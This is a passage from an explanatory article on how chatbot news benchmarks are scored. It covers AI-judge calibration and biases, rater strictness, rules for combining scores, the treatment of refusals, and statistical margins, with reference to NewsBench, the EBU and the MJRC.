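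Clearer rules can raise agreement. With the initial rules for classifying sources, the experts' alpha was 0.74. Forum AI then revised the rules where experts kept disagreeing, and alpha rose to 0.82. That increase was measured on the same items used to revise the rules, which gave the new rules an advantage. But other experts, who hadn't helped write the rules, then reached 0.83 on new items, so the improvement seems to be real. A rule for words such as "most" and "all" might similarly raise agreement on whether claims are true.

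### Calibrating an AI judge

To calibrate an AI judge, testers adjust its instructions until its marks come close to those of experts. Forum AI's procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Specialists label a set of items independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. These labels then stay fixed.
2. The AI judge marks the items, and the testers measure how far it agrees with the labels.
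3. An AI coding agent proposes changes to the judge's instructions where agreement is lowest, and a person reviews each round.
4. The testers stop when agreement no longer improves, or when the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.
5. The judge marks new items, in case its instructions fit only the quirks of the old ones.

Wilde and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "false", precision is the share of the judge's "false" verdicts that match the experts' labels, and recall is the share of the experts' "false" labels that the judge found. Each F1 figure below is an average over the possible labels, with rare labels weighted the same as common ones. The last column shows the share of items that the judge and the experts labeled the same.

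| What the AI judge decided | F1 | Same label as experts |
|---|---|---|
| State control of a source | 0.95 | 97% |
| Neutrality of an answer | 0.85 | 86% |
| Type of source | 0.75 | 79% |
| Lean of a non-neutral answer | 0.73 | 78% |
| Truth of a claim | 0.69 | 74% |

The published figures imply an alpha of about 0.7 between the neutrality judge and the experts' final labels, close to the 0.72 between two experts.

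The 74 per cent agreement on truth is weaker than it looks, because a judge that called every claim true would have matched the experts on about 80 per cent of claims without catching any false ones. The averages imply that NewsBench's judge caught about 77 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of the true ones. It can't wrongly flag true claims this often in the main results, where it flags fewer than 5 per cent of each model's claims, so the test claims were probably much harder than usual. Testers can correct scores for a judge's known error rates only if the test items resemble the ones it normally marks.

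Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether the experts' rules were necessary. They asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to devise their own ways of rating sources, then used Cohen's kappa, a statistic similar to alpha, to measure how well each system picked out bad sources. A judge with the experts' rules scored 0.79, Codex 0.30 and Claude Code 0.03. The gap is large, but Forum AI counted commercial and state-controlled sources as bad, and the agents were not told this. The result also supports Forum AI's business, which depends on expert rules being worth paying for.

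Even the judge with the rules did less well at scoring the sourcing of whole answers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' and were off by 12.8 points out of 100 on average. That error is larger than the gaps between the four models in NewsBench, which are within 8 points of each other for source quality. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the random error, but it would not remove a consistent error in how the judge scores the kind of source that one model prefers.

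### Names, order and length

AI judges' ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on subjects such as health care and Taiwan. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a supposed author, such as "a person from China" or another model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

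When no author was named, the models' average agreement was above 90 per cent. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered it for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 on international relations. It gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

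Companies have since replaced these models, but newer ones also react to labels. Chae and colleagues told ten AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that a set of story ideas was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Ideas labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher out of 7, whoever had actually made them, and all ten judges showed the effect.

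When a judge compares two answers, their order can matter more than their content. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open models judge pairs of answers in both orders. The models picked a different winner after the swap in 55 per cent of cases. Choosing at random would do so in only 50 per cent, so the models were partly judging by position. Testers can show each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, or have the judge score one answer at a time, as NewsBench does.

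Longer answers also tend to get better marks. In a test with eight newer models, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher out of eight. Some of this may be deserved, because completeness was one of the criteria.

### Do AI judges favour their own family?

A model may give its own answers high marks because they are good, not because it is biased towards them. Ansari and colleagues controlled for this by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

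Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the gap slightly, and removing the scoring criteria hardly changed it. The models were therefore probably responding to a familiar style or choice of content. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear how often these higher rankings were justified.

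Awuni and colleagues looked for the same bias towards related models. No model judged its own answers, but judges supported answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Judges also found text from related models easier to predict, and allowing for this removed 61 per cent of the measured effect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters in seven languages and found that most judges favoured related models more than people and unrelated judges did.

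Not every test finds this bias. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, it disappeared when the judges saw no labels and the researchers controlled for the quality of the work and the strictness of the judges. But those judges saw only lists of ideas that models had picked from a fixed collection, so there was no prose style that could seem familiar. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used written answers and found no strong pattern, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Because chatbot answers are prose, testers should assume some bias is likely and measure it. Precise criteria won't necessarily remove it, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges used a rubric.

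NewsBench's judges come from only two of the four model families it tested. An Anthropic model judged neutrality, and OpenAI models judged everything else. Judges favoring their own family can't explain all the results, because GPT-5.5 came only third for sources and had the most lopsided lean when judged by OpenAI models.

A panel of judges from several companies is safer than one judge, especially if testers exclude judges related to a product from scoring it. The choice of panel can matter a lot. In Awuni and colleagues' study, using a different mix of judges changed the results of 18.5 per cent of comparisons between pairs of answers. But excluding related judges gives each product a different panel, so testers also have to correct for how strict each judge is.

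### Strict and lenient raters

Chae and colleagues' judges differed widely in strictness. Mistral Large 3 gave the other models' work an average of 6.0 out of 7, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 3.5. A chatbot scored only by Mistral would look far better than one scored only by Claude.

A judge can also favour its own answers while scoring them strictly. In Ansari and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less out of 5 than the other judges did. But it still ranked them above 94 per cent of the competing answers, because it scored those even more harshly.

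People vary in the same way, and this can make alpha very low even when they agree on which answers are better. Suppose one expert gives half the answers a 5 and the rest a 4, and a colleague gives every answer one point less. They rank the answers identically, but alpha is close to 0. Alpha also doesn't show which rater is stricter. In the worked example, it would be 0.38 whether each rater was harsher on ten of the disputed answers or one rater was harsher on all 20. Testers should therefore publish each rater's average mark alongside alpha.

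The simplest remedy is for every rater to mark every chatbot on the same questions, so that a strict rater lowers every chatbot's scores equally. If there are too many answers for that, the raters can all mark a shared sample, which the testers can use to estimate each rater's strictness and adjust the other marks. Subtracting each rater's average without a shared sample is risky, because a rater with a low average may have received worse answers.

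### Blind scoring, politics and conflicts of interest

In blind scoring, raters don't know which chatbot wrote an answer. The EBU's journalists marked this way. The MJRC's experts could have done the same by swapping the answers they had collected, with the chatbots' names removed, before marking. Even then, a rater who uses ChatGPT every day may recognise its layout. Testers can check for this by asking raters to guess the chatbot after marking each answer.

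Blind scoring protects the ranking of the chatbots, but it doesn't correct a bias against chatbots in general. The EBU's journalists work for competitors of all four products, and they scored answers that were supposed to use their own employer's material. They were the most likely to notice a distorted quotation from one of their own articles, but also had the most reason to be annoyed by it.

The broadcasters reviewed every significant issue, which should have removed unfounded complaints. They didn't do the same for answers that journalists had passed, so the review probably lowered the total number of significant issues more than it raised it. A better test of bias would be to mix in some paragraphs by human journalists, without telling the raters, and count how many were marked as having a significant issue.

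AI companies that test their own models have the opposite motive. Anthropic's results from November 2025 show no obvious favouritism. According to *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, two Claude models scored 95 per cent, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97) and Grok 4 (96) but ahead of GPT-5 (89). A company can still choose a test that suits its product, even if it scores honestly.

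Raters' own politics matter most for neutrality and balance. In the Washington Post's test, one reporter sorted the arguments into left-leaning and right-leaning, and an OpenAI model agreed with the reporter 98 per cent of the time. This agreement doesn't show that a conservative and a progressive would have sorted the arguments the same way. Schaul disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, but there is no sign that this helped OpenAI, whose model got the most one-sided result of those tested.

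Forum AI recruits experts with a range of views and has a bipartisan advisory board. Calculating alpha between left-leaning and right-leaning experts who have marked the same answers would test more directly whether the raters' politics affect their scores. If the two groups agree with each other about as well as experts who share the same politics do, readers have little reason to worry about the raters' views.

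### Which comparisons report agreement

Of the three large comparisons, only NewsBench publishes a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The EBU describes its briefings and checks in detail but gives no such measure, and it doesn't mention two journalists marking the same answer independently. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently, but they don't estimate by how much. The Post's figure of 98 per cent agreement isn't corrected for chance.

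Reporting agreement takes a fair amount of extra marking. NewsBench's experts double-marked about 160 answers for neutrality, and the interval around their alpha still runs from 0.60, below Forum AI's threshold, to 0.83, well above it. The MJRC probably has about 240 sets of marks, so it would need a second expert for most of them. The EBU could have had a second journalist mark 300 of its answers, about a tenth of the total, by giving each of its 271 journalists roughly one extra answer.

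## Combining the scores into one number

Even with reliable marks for all four qualities, testers can't produce a ranking until they decide how far a good mark on one quality can make up for a bad mark on another. Statisticians face the same problem when they rank countries on subjects such as innovation. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, sets out their methods. It treats all weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them, and recommends that anyone who publishes a combined score explain the choice of weights and test how much it affects the results.

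### What a plain average allows

Most AI benchmarks rank models by the plain average of their scores, according to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), and Dragomir and colleagues did the same for the MJRC's Overall score. Suppose an answer is calm, impartial and covers every side, but gets several important facts wrong. It might score 5 for neutrality, 2 for factuality, 5 for balance and 5 for tone. Its average is 4.25, so it beats an answer that scores 4 on everything. Other rules give different results:

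| Combining rule | Answer scoring 5, 2, 5, 5 | Answer scoring 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| Neutrality and tone merged into one quality | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Geometric mean | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Factuality counted twice | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.64 | 4.00 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 |

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. A plain average is a weighted average with equal weights. In this example, the two answers tie if factuality counts one and a half times as much as each of the other qualities. The OECD points out that such weights work as rates of exchange. With the MJRC's equal weights, an extra point for tone makes up for a lost point on factuality, which few people would accept in an answer about how to vote.

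Neutrality and tone also overlap in the MJRC's rubric, and together they make up half the total. If they mostly measure the same restrained style, style counts for 50 per cent and factuality for only 25. Merging them into one criterion gives style, factuality and balance a third of the total each, and the two answers tie.

A strong correlation isn't enough reason to merge two qualities, however. In the OECD's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but someone could still want to count both. Uneven weighting also doesn't always change the result much. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI models on financial tasks, AI judges scored six of the nine measures and so had two thirds of the weight. Giving the groups of measures equal weight swapped only one pair in the middle of the ranking of 13 models. The MJRC's web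 edition doesn't give each chatbot's averages for the four qualities, so readers can't check Grok's first place the same way.

### Rules that punish a weak quality

To get the geometric mean of four scores, testers multiply them and take the fourth root. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have a plain average of 6, but the uneven country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Adding a point to one of its 1s would raise that mean by 19 per cent, while adding a point to one of the even country's scores would raise its mean by only 4 per cent. A company that wanted a higher rank under this rule would therefore have a good reason to work on the quality where its chatbot scores lowest.

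The geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. If the MJRC's scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the two answers in the table would get 2.83 and 3.00 rather than 3.98 and 4.00, a much clearer difference. A single 0 would also reduce the whole result to 0.

The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals (1 divided by each score). *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, uses it to stop models with one serious weakness from ranking too high. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have a plain average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6, apparently by mistake).

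Under the lowest-score rule, strengths can't make up for a weakness because only the lowest score counts. But this also means an answer scoring 5, 2, 5, 5 would tie with one scoring 2 throughout.

Testers should apply these rules to each answer before averaging. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers get a 1 for factuality, the other half get a 1 for balance, and all other marks are 5. The chatbot averages 3 for both qualities. That looks mediocre, but every answer has a serious failing.

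### NewsBench recombined

Wilde and colleagues published three scores for each model but did not combine them. The table does so in several ways. The scores are for the model versions of 10 May 2026.

| Combining rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 74.2 | 79.1 | **80.1** | 67.0 |
| Geometric mean | 73.3 | 79.0 | **79.7** | 66.6 |
| Neutrality counted twice | 76.2 | **80.1** | 78.8 | 67.8 |
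| Lowest of the three scores | 58.9 | **75.4** | 74.3 | 57.1 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.47 | **0.63** | 0.04 | −1.14 |
| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | 6 | **5** | 7 | 12 |
| Plain average, with share of claims not false as factuality | **86.5** | 86.2 | 82.8 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest plain average, although it came third on both neutrality and sources. Its pass rate for factuality was 15.7 points above Gemini's, more than the 8.2 points it trailed Gemini by on neutrality and the 4.5 on sources combined. The models' factuality scores range over 34 points, compared with 13 for neutrality and 8 for sources. Factuality therefore largely determines the order, even though the average gives all three scores the same weight.

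Counting neutrality twice doubles GPT-5.5's deficit on it and puts Gemini ahead. The two models already tie when neutrality counts about 1.4 times as much as each of the other scores, which raises its share of the total from 33 to 41 per cent.

Gemini also wins on the lowest-score rule, but the rule compares two different measures here. Gemini's lowest score is the percentage of its answers without a false claim, 75.4, and GPT-5.5's is its average score for source quality, 74.3 out of 100. There is no reason to think a point on one scale is worth a point on the other.

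The usual remedy for different scales is to standardise the scores. For each quality, the tester subtracts the four models' average from each model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, so that every quality has the same spread. Claude's lead of 7.2 points over GPT-5.5 on sources then counts almost as much as GPT-5.5's lead of 32.2 points over Claude on factuality. Claude's lead on neutrality puts it ahead of GPT-5.5 overall, so the order becomes Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.5, Grok.

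Standardising the scores before combining them is hard to justify for most readers. The models' scores for sources were close together, and standardising turns small differences into large ones. It would be better to ask experts how many points of source quality are worth one point of factuality, although their answers would also be value judgements.

The last row keeps equal weights but measures factuality by claims instead of whole answers. The share of claims that were not false varied only from 95.7 to 99.2 per cent across the models, so factuality hardly affects the order, and Claude rises from third place to first. A tester can therefore change the winner without changing the weights, by choosing a different measure of the same quality.

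Some results don't depend on these choices. Grok is last in every row, and it would be last in any weighted average of the three published scores because it has the lowest score on each. Gemini would be first or second in any such average with positive weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a study of how models adapt their wording to a prompt, similarly reports that its top four models and bottom two stayed the same under every combined score the researchers tried.

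In larger comparisons, changing the rule for combining scores often leaves the general order similar, but individual systems may change places. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests systems that continue stories in text, pictures and speech, compared 18 ways of combining the scores of 32 systems. The new rankings had correlations of at least 0.905 with the original, but some had a different winner. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a test of 42 small models that interpret images, some models moved by up to ten places when the researchers switched from the harmonic mean to the plain average.

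### Rankings from comparisons and votes

The sum of ranks uses only each model's place on each quality, not its score. It is a version of a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. His contemporary Condorcet compared candidates two at a time. Gemini also wins on NewsBench by Condorcet's method, because it beats both GPT-5.5 and Claude on two of the three qualities and Grok on all three.

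Both methods avoid adding up scores on different scales, but they ignore the size of each lead. GPT-5.5's lead of 15.7 points over Gemini on factuality counts no more than Claude's lead of 2.7 points over Gemini on sources. Condorcet's method may also produce no winner. In one of his examples, which the OECD retells with 60 indicators, *a* beats *b* by 33 to 27, *b* beats *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* beats *a* by 35 to 25. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

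*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examined a benchmark with 24 tasks and found that ranking by average win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, was the hardest rule to manipulate. The median measure of robustness was 21 tasks for average win rate and 13 for the plain average. This advantage matters if a company is willing to train its model for the test.

Users' votes can replace scores altogether. On the website LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then estimates a strength, θ, for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that model *x* beats model *y* is

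1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θₓ − θᵧ)))

Two models with equal strengths each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher wins 73 per cent of the time. The site ranks models by these strengths. A vote combines all the qualities at once, so nobody has to set weights or can see which ones the voters used.

Voters often can't check the facts and may care about other things. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search, and treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers with varied sources but fewer citations in total. AI judges' preferences differed between models and between question sets.

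A ranking by votes can also leave a large minority badly served. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of users rank six models from *a* to *f*, and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so a user from the minority who tries the top three models gets their three least favourite. In a second example, opinions are more varied and everyone's favourite is in the top three, but the votes between each pair of models are the same as in the first, so Bradley–Terry produces the same ranking.

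Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that limits the share of users who would prefer a model outside the top few places to every model in them. For the top three, the ideal limit is a third of users, which the 40 per cent minority in their example exceeds. On contested subjects, such a minority could easily be one side of a political dispute. An overall vote might then reward a chatbot for agreeing with the larger side rather than for being neutral.

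### The 90 per cent headline

If an answer counts as flawed when it has any fault, strengths can't make up for weaknesses as they can in an average. The share of answers counted as flawed is at least the rate of the most common fault and at most the sum of all the fault rates, depending on how often faults occur in the same answers.

NewsBench's published figures put the share of answers with a neutrality or factuality fault at 25 to 34 per cent for GPT-5.5, 25 to 42 for Gemini, 41 to 59 for Claude and 43 to 73 for Grok. GPT-5.5 therefore beats Claude and Grok on these two qualities under an any-fault rule, but the figures don't show whether it beats Gemini.

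Forum AI used an any-fault rule for its headline that 90 per cent of answers about the American midterm elections were flawed. A rough calculation from its published rates gives a much lower total. Suppose that, besides the 36 per cent of election answers with a factual error, 22 per cent failed on neutrality and 15 per cent cited a state-controlled outlet, as across all topics, and that the faults occurred independently. The total would be

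1 − (0.64 × 0.78 × 0.85) = 0.58

or 58 per cent. If citing any commercial source also counts as a fault, at the overall rate of 45 per cent, the total rises to 77 per cent. It could reach 90 only if the faults overlapped less than chance would produce, or if election answers were considerably worse than others.

Faults usually overlap more than they would by chance. In the EBU's 2025 test, if faults in sourcing, accuracy, context and opinion had been independent, about 55 per cent of answers would have had at least one. The actual figure was 45 per cent, even with editorialisation included.

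The definition of a source fault therefore matters a lot. Some commercial sources are clearly unsuitable, such as the ammunition seller Ammo.com, which Claude and Grok both cited on what liberals think about gun regulation. But an investment bank may be a good source for a market forecast, and Forum AI itself accepts that commercial citations "are not automatically problematic".

Its published source rates also count answers with at least one weak source, so answers with more citations are more likely to fail. The same is true of answers with more claims on factuality. A thorough answer with one weak source among twelve would count as flawed, the same as an answer that gave the wrong voting deadline.

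The headline figure of 90 per cent also combines four models that performed very differently, so it doesn't help a reader choose between them. According to The Star, Grok made a factual error in nearly 52 per cent of its election answers. If every model answered the same questions, the other three averaged about 31 per cent. Forum AI could settle most of these questions by publishing, for each model, how many election answers had each fault alone and each combination of faults.

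### Refusals and missing scores

Under the MJRC's rubric, a polite refusal could reasonably get 5 for neutrality, factuality and tone, and 1 for balance. Its average would be 4.00, the same as an answer that scores 4 on everything.

Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions and averages 4.0, while another answers only 60, averages 4.3 on those and refuses the rest. If the testers leave out refusals, the second chatbot wins with 4.3. If they give each refusal a 4, it still wins with 4.18. If they give each refusal a 1 for every quality, it loses with 2.98. The last rule is too harsh in most comparisons because some refusals are sensible, but the testers should at least choose a rule before they see the results.

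Leaving out refusals can even reverse the order of two chatbots. In this invented example, each chatbot gets 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones:

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total right, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Chatbot B | 42 of 50 (84%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |

Chatbot B is less accurate on both kinds of question but has the better total, because it refused 40 of the hard ones. The OECD warns that dropping incomplete cases is safe only if the gaps are random. Refusals are rarely random, because chatbots mostly refuse sensitive questions. Comparing chatbots only on questions that all of them answered removes this distortion, as long as the testers publish the refusal rates next to the result.

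NewsBench has a similar gap in its source scores, since Wilde and colleagues left out answers that cited nothing. The source averages, and any total that includes them, may therefore cover different questions for different models. A model that cites excellent sources in half its answers and none in the other half could get 90 out of 100, but it would get 45 if answers without sources counted as zero. A zero would be unfair when the user asked for a speech, but a missing source matters more in an answer full of statistics.

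### Averaging by topic or by answer

Testers also have to decide whether to give every answer or every topic the same weight. According to Statement, 26 per cent of NewsBench answers on lasting subjects contained an error, compared with 44 per cent of those on breaking news. Counting every answer equally gives an overall error rate of about 30 per cent, while weighting the two topics equally gives 35 per cent from the same answers. For someone who uses a chatbot mainly for breaking news, the 44 per cent figure is the most relevant.

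Dragomir and colleagues combined their scores by country and topic, so that a topic with more prompts didn't count for more. This suits a comparison of countries, but it makes less sense for describing what a typical user sees, because Romanian drug policy counts as much as British immigration however often people ask about each. A tester who knows how often users ask about each topic can use those shares as weights. Without that data, separate results for each topic are more useful than a combined score based on guessed weights.

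### The case for one number, and for a profile

Eight chatbots with four scores each make 32 numbers, and most people choosing a chatbot won't study them all. A single score shows them which chatbot did best overall. The OECD notes that such scores attract media attention and make it easier to follow progress over time. Without an official total, each company can advertise the score that suits it. On NewsBench, Google could advertise the best neutrality, OpenAI the best factuality and Anthropic the best sources.

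But very different products can have similar totals. The OECD's main example is a United Nations index of technology, in which Finland scored 74 out of 100 and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 for patents and Japan 100, while for university enrolment in science and engineering Finland scored 100 and Japan 36, so the totals are a poor guide to where to set up a laboratory.

A good total can also hide failures that matter to voters. *Polistemics* (2026) tested three models on information about the German and Dutch elections of 2025 and found high overall scores. The models were reliable when the evidence was clear but not when it was missing, vague or contradictory. They also made political language milder.

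Separate scores are therefore the better main result, with a combined score added for readers in a hurry. Testers should set the weights in advance, for example by asking a group of users to divide 100 points among the qualities. The OECD describes this method with experts rather than users. Testers could also refuse to recommend any chatbot that scores below a minimum for factuality, however well it writes.

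If the separate scores are public, readers can use their own weights. Someone checking voting rules might give 70 per cent of the weight to factuality and 15 per cent each to neutrality and sources. GPT-5.5 would then score 86 and Gemini 77, based on NewsBench's figures. A teacher preparing a class debate might give the 70 per cent to neutrality instead. Gemini would then lead with 81, followed by Claude with 79 and GPT-5.5 with 77.

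## How large a difference must be to count

When a teacher gives neutrality 70 per cent of the weight, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 81 to 79 on NewsBench's figures. With other prompts on the same subjects, both models would have scored slightly differently, and Claude might have come out ahead. Before ranking two chatbots, testers need to estimate how much the gap between them would change with different prompts.

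### More topics or more answers

A chatbot's score depends partly on luck, because the testers may happen to pick topics it is strong on, and it may happen to give unusually good answers. Asking more questions about each topic reduces the effect of luck on the answers but not on the choice of topics.

In this invented comparison, the true gap between two chatbots varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Within a topic, it varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The last column gives the 95 per cent margin. If the testers repeated the comparison many times with new topics, about 95 per cent of the gaps they measured would be within this margin of the true average gap.

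| Topics | Answers per topic from each chatbot | Answers from each chatbot | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.08 |

With 30 topics, collecting 100 answers per topic instead of 10 hardly reduces the margin of error. A tester who asks one question on each of 300 topics gets a much smaller margin than one who asks 100 questions on each of 30, and needs only a tenth as many questions.

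Asking the same question again has similar limits. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with questions that range evenly from very easy to very hard. Collecting two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. However many answers testers collect, the reduction can never exceed two thirds, which would make the margin of error about 42 per cent smaller. Testers should also spread the repeats over several days, because Full Fact found that answers can change from one day to the next.

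The Washington Post asked each of its 30 policy questions five times, but its margin of error should still be based on 30 questions, because repeated answers don't count as new questions. Testers who use an API can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

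### How many marks are behind an MJRC average

The MJRC's country averages for single qualities are all multiples of 1/16, rounded to two decimal places (4.69, for example, is 75/16). This suggests that each chatbot got only one mark per quality on each topic, however many prompts the raters sent. The web edition gives 21 of these averages, counting both ends of a range that covers Mexico, Romania and Colombia. If each average came from hundreds of marks, only three or four of the 21 would be likely to fit this pattern.

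Eight chatbots and two topics per country give 16 whole-number marks, the number the pattern requires. Eight marks would be too few, because they couldn't produce an average of 4.69. With 32 marks, some averages would probably fall between the sixteenths, such as 4.03 or 4.09. The MJRC rounds 4.125 down to 4.12 but 4.375 up to 4.38, which also fits, because some software rounds exact halves this way by default.

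This is an inference from rounded figures. For example, the raters may have marked every answer and then rounded the result for each topic to a whole number. The Media and Journalism Research Center states that its full report documents all the data and scoring protocols, so the tables there should settle the question. Even one country average of 4.10 for neutrality, for example, would rule out whole-number marks, because no 16 of them can average 4.10. The chatbots' Overall averages can't settle it, because each covers 120 marks (30 topics with four marks each), and an average of 120 whole numbers can round to any two-decimal figure.

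If the inference is right, ChatGPT's 4.10 is an average of 30 topic scores. The hundreds of prompts may have made each score more reliable, but the sample size for comparing chatbots is still 30.

### The margin in the MJRC's ranking

Each topic gives one gap between two chatbots, such as Grok's score on the caste system minus Gemini's. If *s* is the standard deviation of the 30 gaps, the 95 per cent margin on their average is

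2.05 × *s* / √30

The multiplier of 2.05 is for 30 topics and falls towards 1.96 as the number of topics grows. The web edition doesn't give the scores for each topic, so *s* has to be a guess. If *s* were 0.6, the gap would be within 0.6 points of its average on about two thirds of topics, and the margin would be 0.22.

The last column below estimates how often the order would reverse if the MJRC repeated its study with 30 new topics of the same kind, assuming the published gap is the true one.

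| Free versions, 2025 | Overall averages | Gap | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Gemini | 4.59 and 4.35 | 0.24 | 1% |
| Gemini and ChatGPT | 4.35 and 4.10 | 0.25 | 1% |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | 4.10 and 4.03 | 0.07 | 26% |
| DeepSeek and Meta AI | 3.78 and 3.63 | 0.15 | 9% |
| Grok and Meta AI | 4.59 and 3.63 | 0.96 | almost never |

ChatGPT and Perplexity can't be ranked against each other. The 0.07 gap between them would be outside the margin only if *s* were below 0.19, which is unlikely when the score for each topic moves in steps of a quarter point. Grok's lead over Gemini is barely outside the margin, and that result depends on the guess for *s*. The margin would be 0.15 if *s* were 0.4 and 0.30 if it were 0.8. Grok's lead over Meta AI is outside the margin in either case.

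Even 0.22 may be too small, because the topics come in pairs from the same country and the same experts probably marked both. If the two gaps in every pair were identical, the MJRC would in effect have 15 topics and a margin of 0.33, which is larger than Grok's lead over Gemini. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. (The standard error is the margin before multiplying by 1.96 or 2.05.)

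The MJRC would need about 140 topics, nearly five times as many as it used, to narrow the margin to 0.1. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of topics, so halving the margin requires four times as many topics.

A margin of 0.1 still wouldn't reliably reveal a true gap of 0.1. Half the time the measured gap would be smaller than the true one, and so inside the margin. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap *d*, Miller's formula, simplified for one score per topic, requires

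*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

topics. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 280 topics. Turned around, the formula shows that 30 topics are enough to detect only gaps of about 0.3 or more with the same reliability.

These calculations treat the topics as a random sample, but Dragomir and colleagues picked them deliberately, so at best the margin applies to other sensitive topics in media, government and human rights.

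### Why chatbots compare better than countries

Strict experts and difficult topics lower every chatbot's scores, so they have little effect on the gaps between chatbots. Miller therefore recommends calculating the gap on each question and then averaging the gaps, instead of treating the two models' scores as unrelated. The variance of the gap is

Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

where the covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is larger when both models do well on the same questions. If each chatbot's scores vary by 0.6 and have a correlation of 0.5, the gap also varies by 0.6, as in the estimate above. Treating the same scores as unrelated would raise the margin from 0.22 to about 0.31.

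Comparisons between countries don't have this advantage, because the countries had different topics and mostly different experts. Suppose all 15 countries got equally good answers and their panels differed in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest panel would average about half a point, which is roughly the gap Dragomir and colleagues report between their top and bottom countries. Small differences between panels could therefore produce the whole range, and sending more prompts wouldn't reduce it.

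Two topics per country are also too few to estimate a margin. The multiplier rises from 2.05 to 12.7 when there are only two observations. A country that averaged 4.4 on one topic and 4.1 on the other would have a margin of 1.9 points, nearly half the scale. It is safer to compare scores within one panel, as in the finding that answers about France did worse on balance than on neutrality.

Experts on a single panel may still prefer a particular chatbot's style. If most of them liked long answers with recent figures, Grok would gain on topic after topic, and readers could not tell this from the margin.

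### NewsBench's pass rates

In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed NewsBench's neutrality test 83.0 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 82.2 per cent of the time. Wilde and colleagues give no error margins for these rates, but readers can calculate them. The standard error of a pass rate *p* from *n* independent prompts is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

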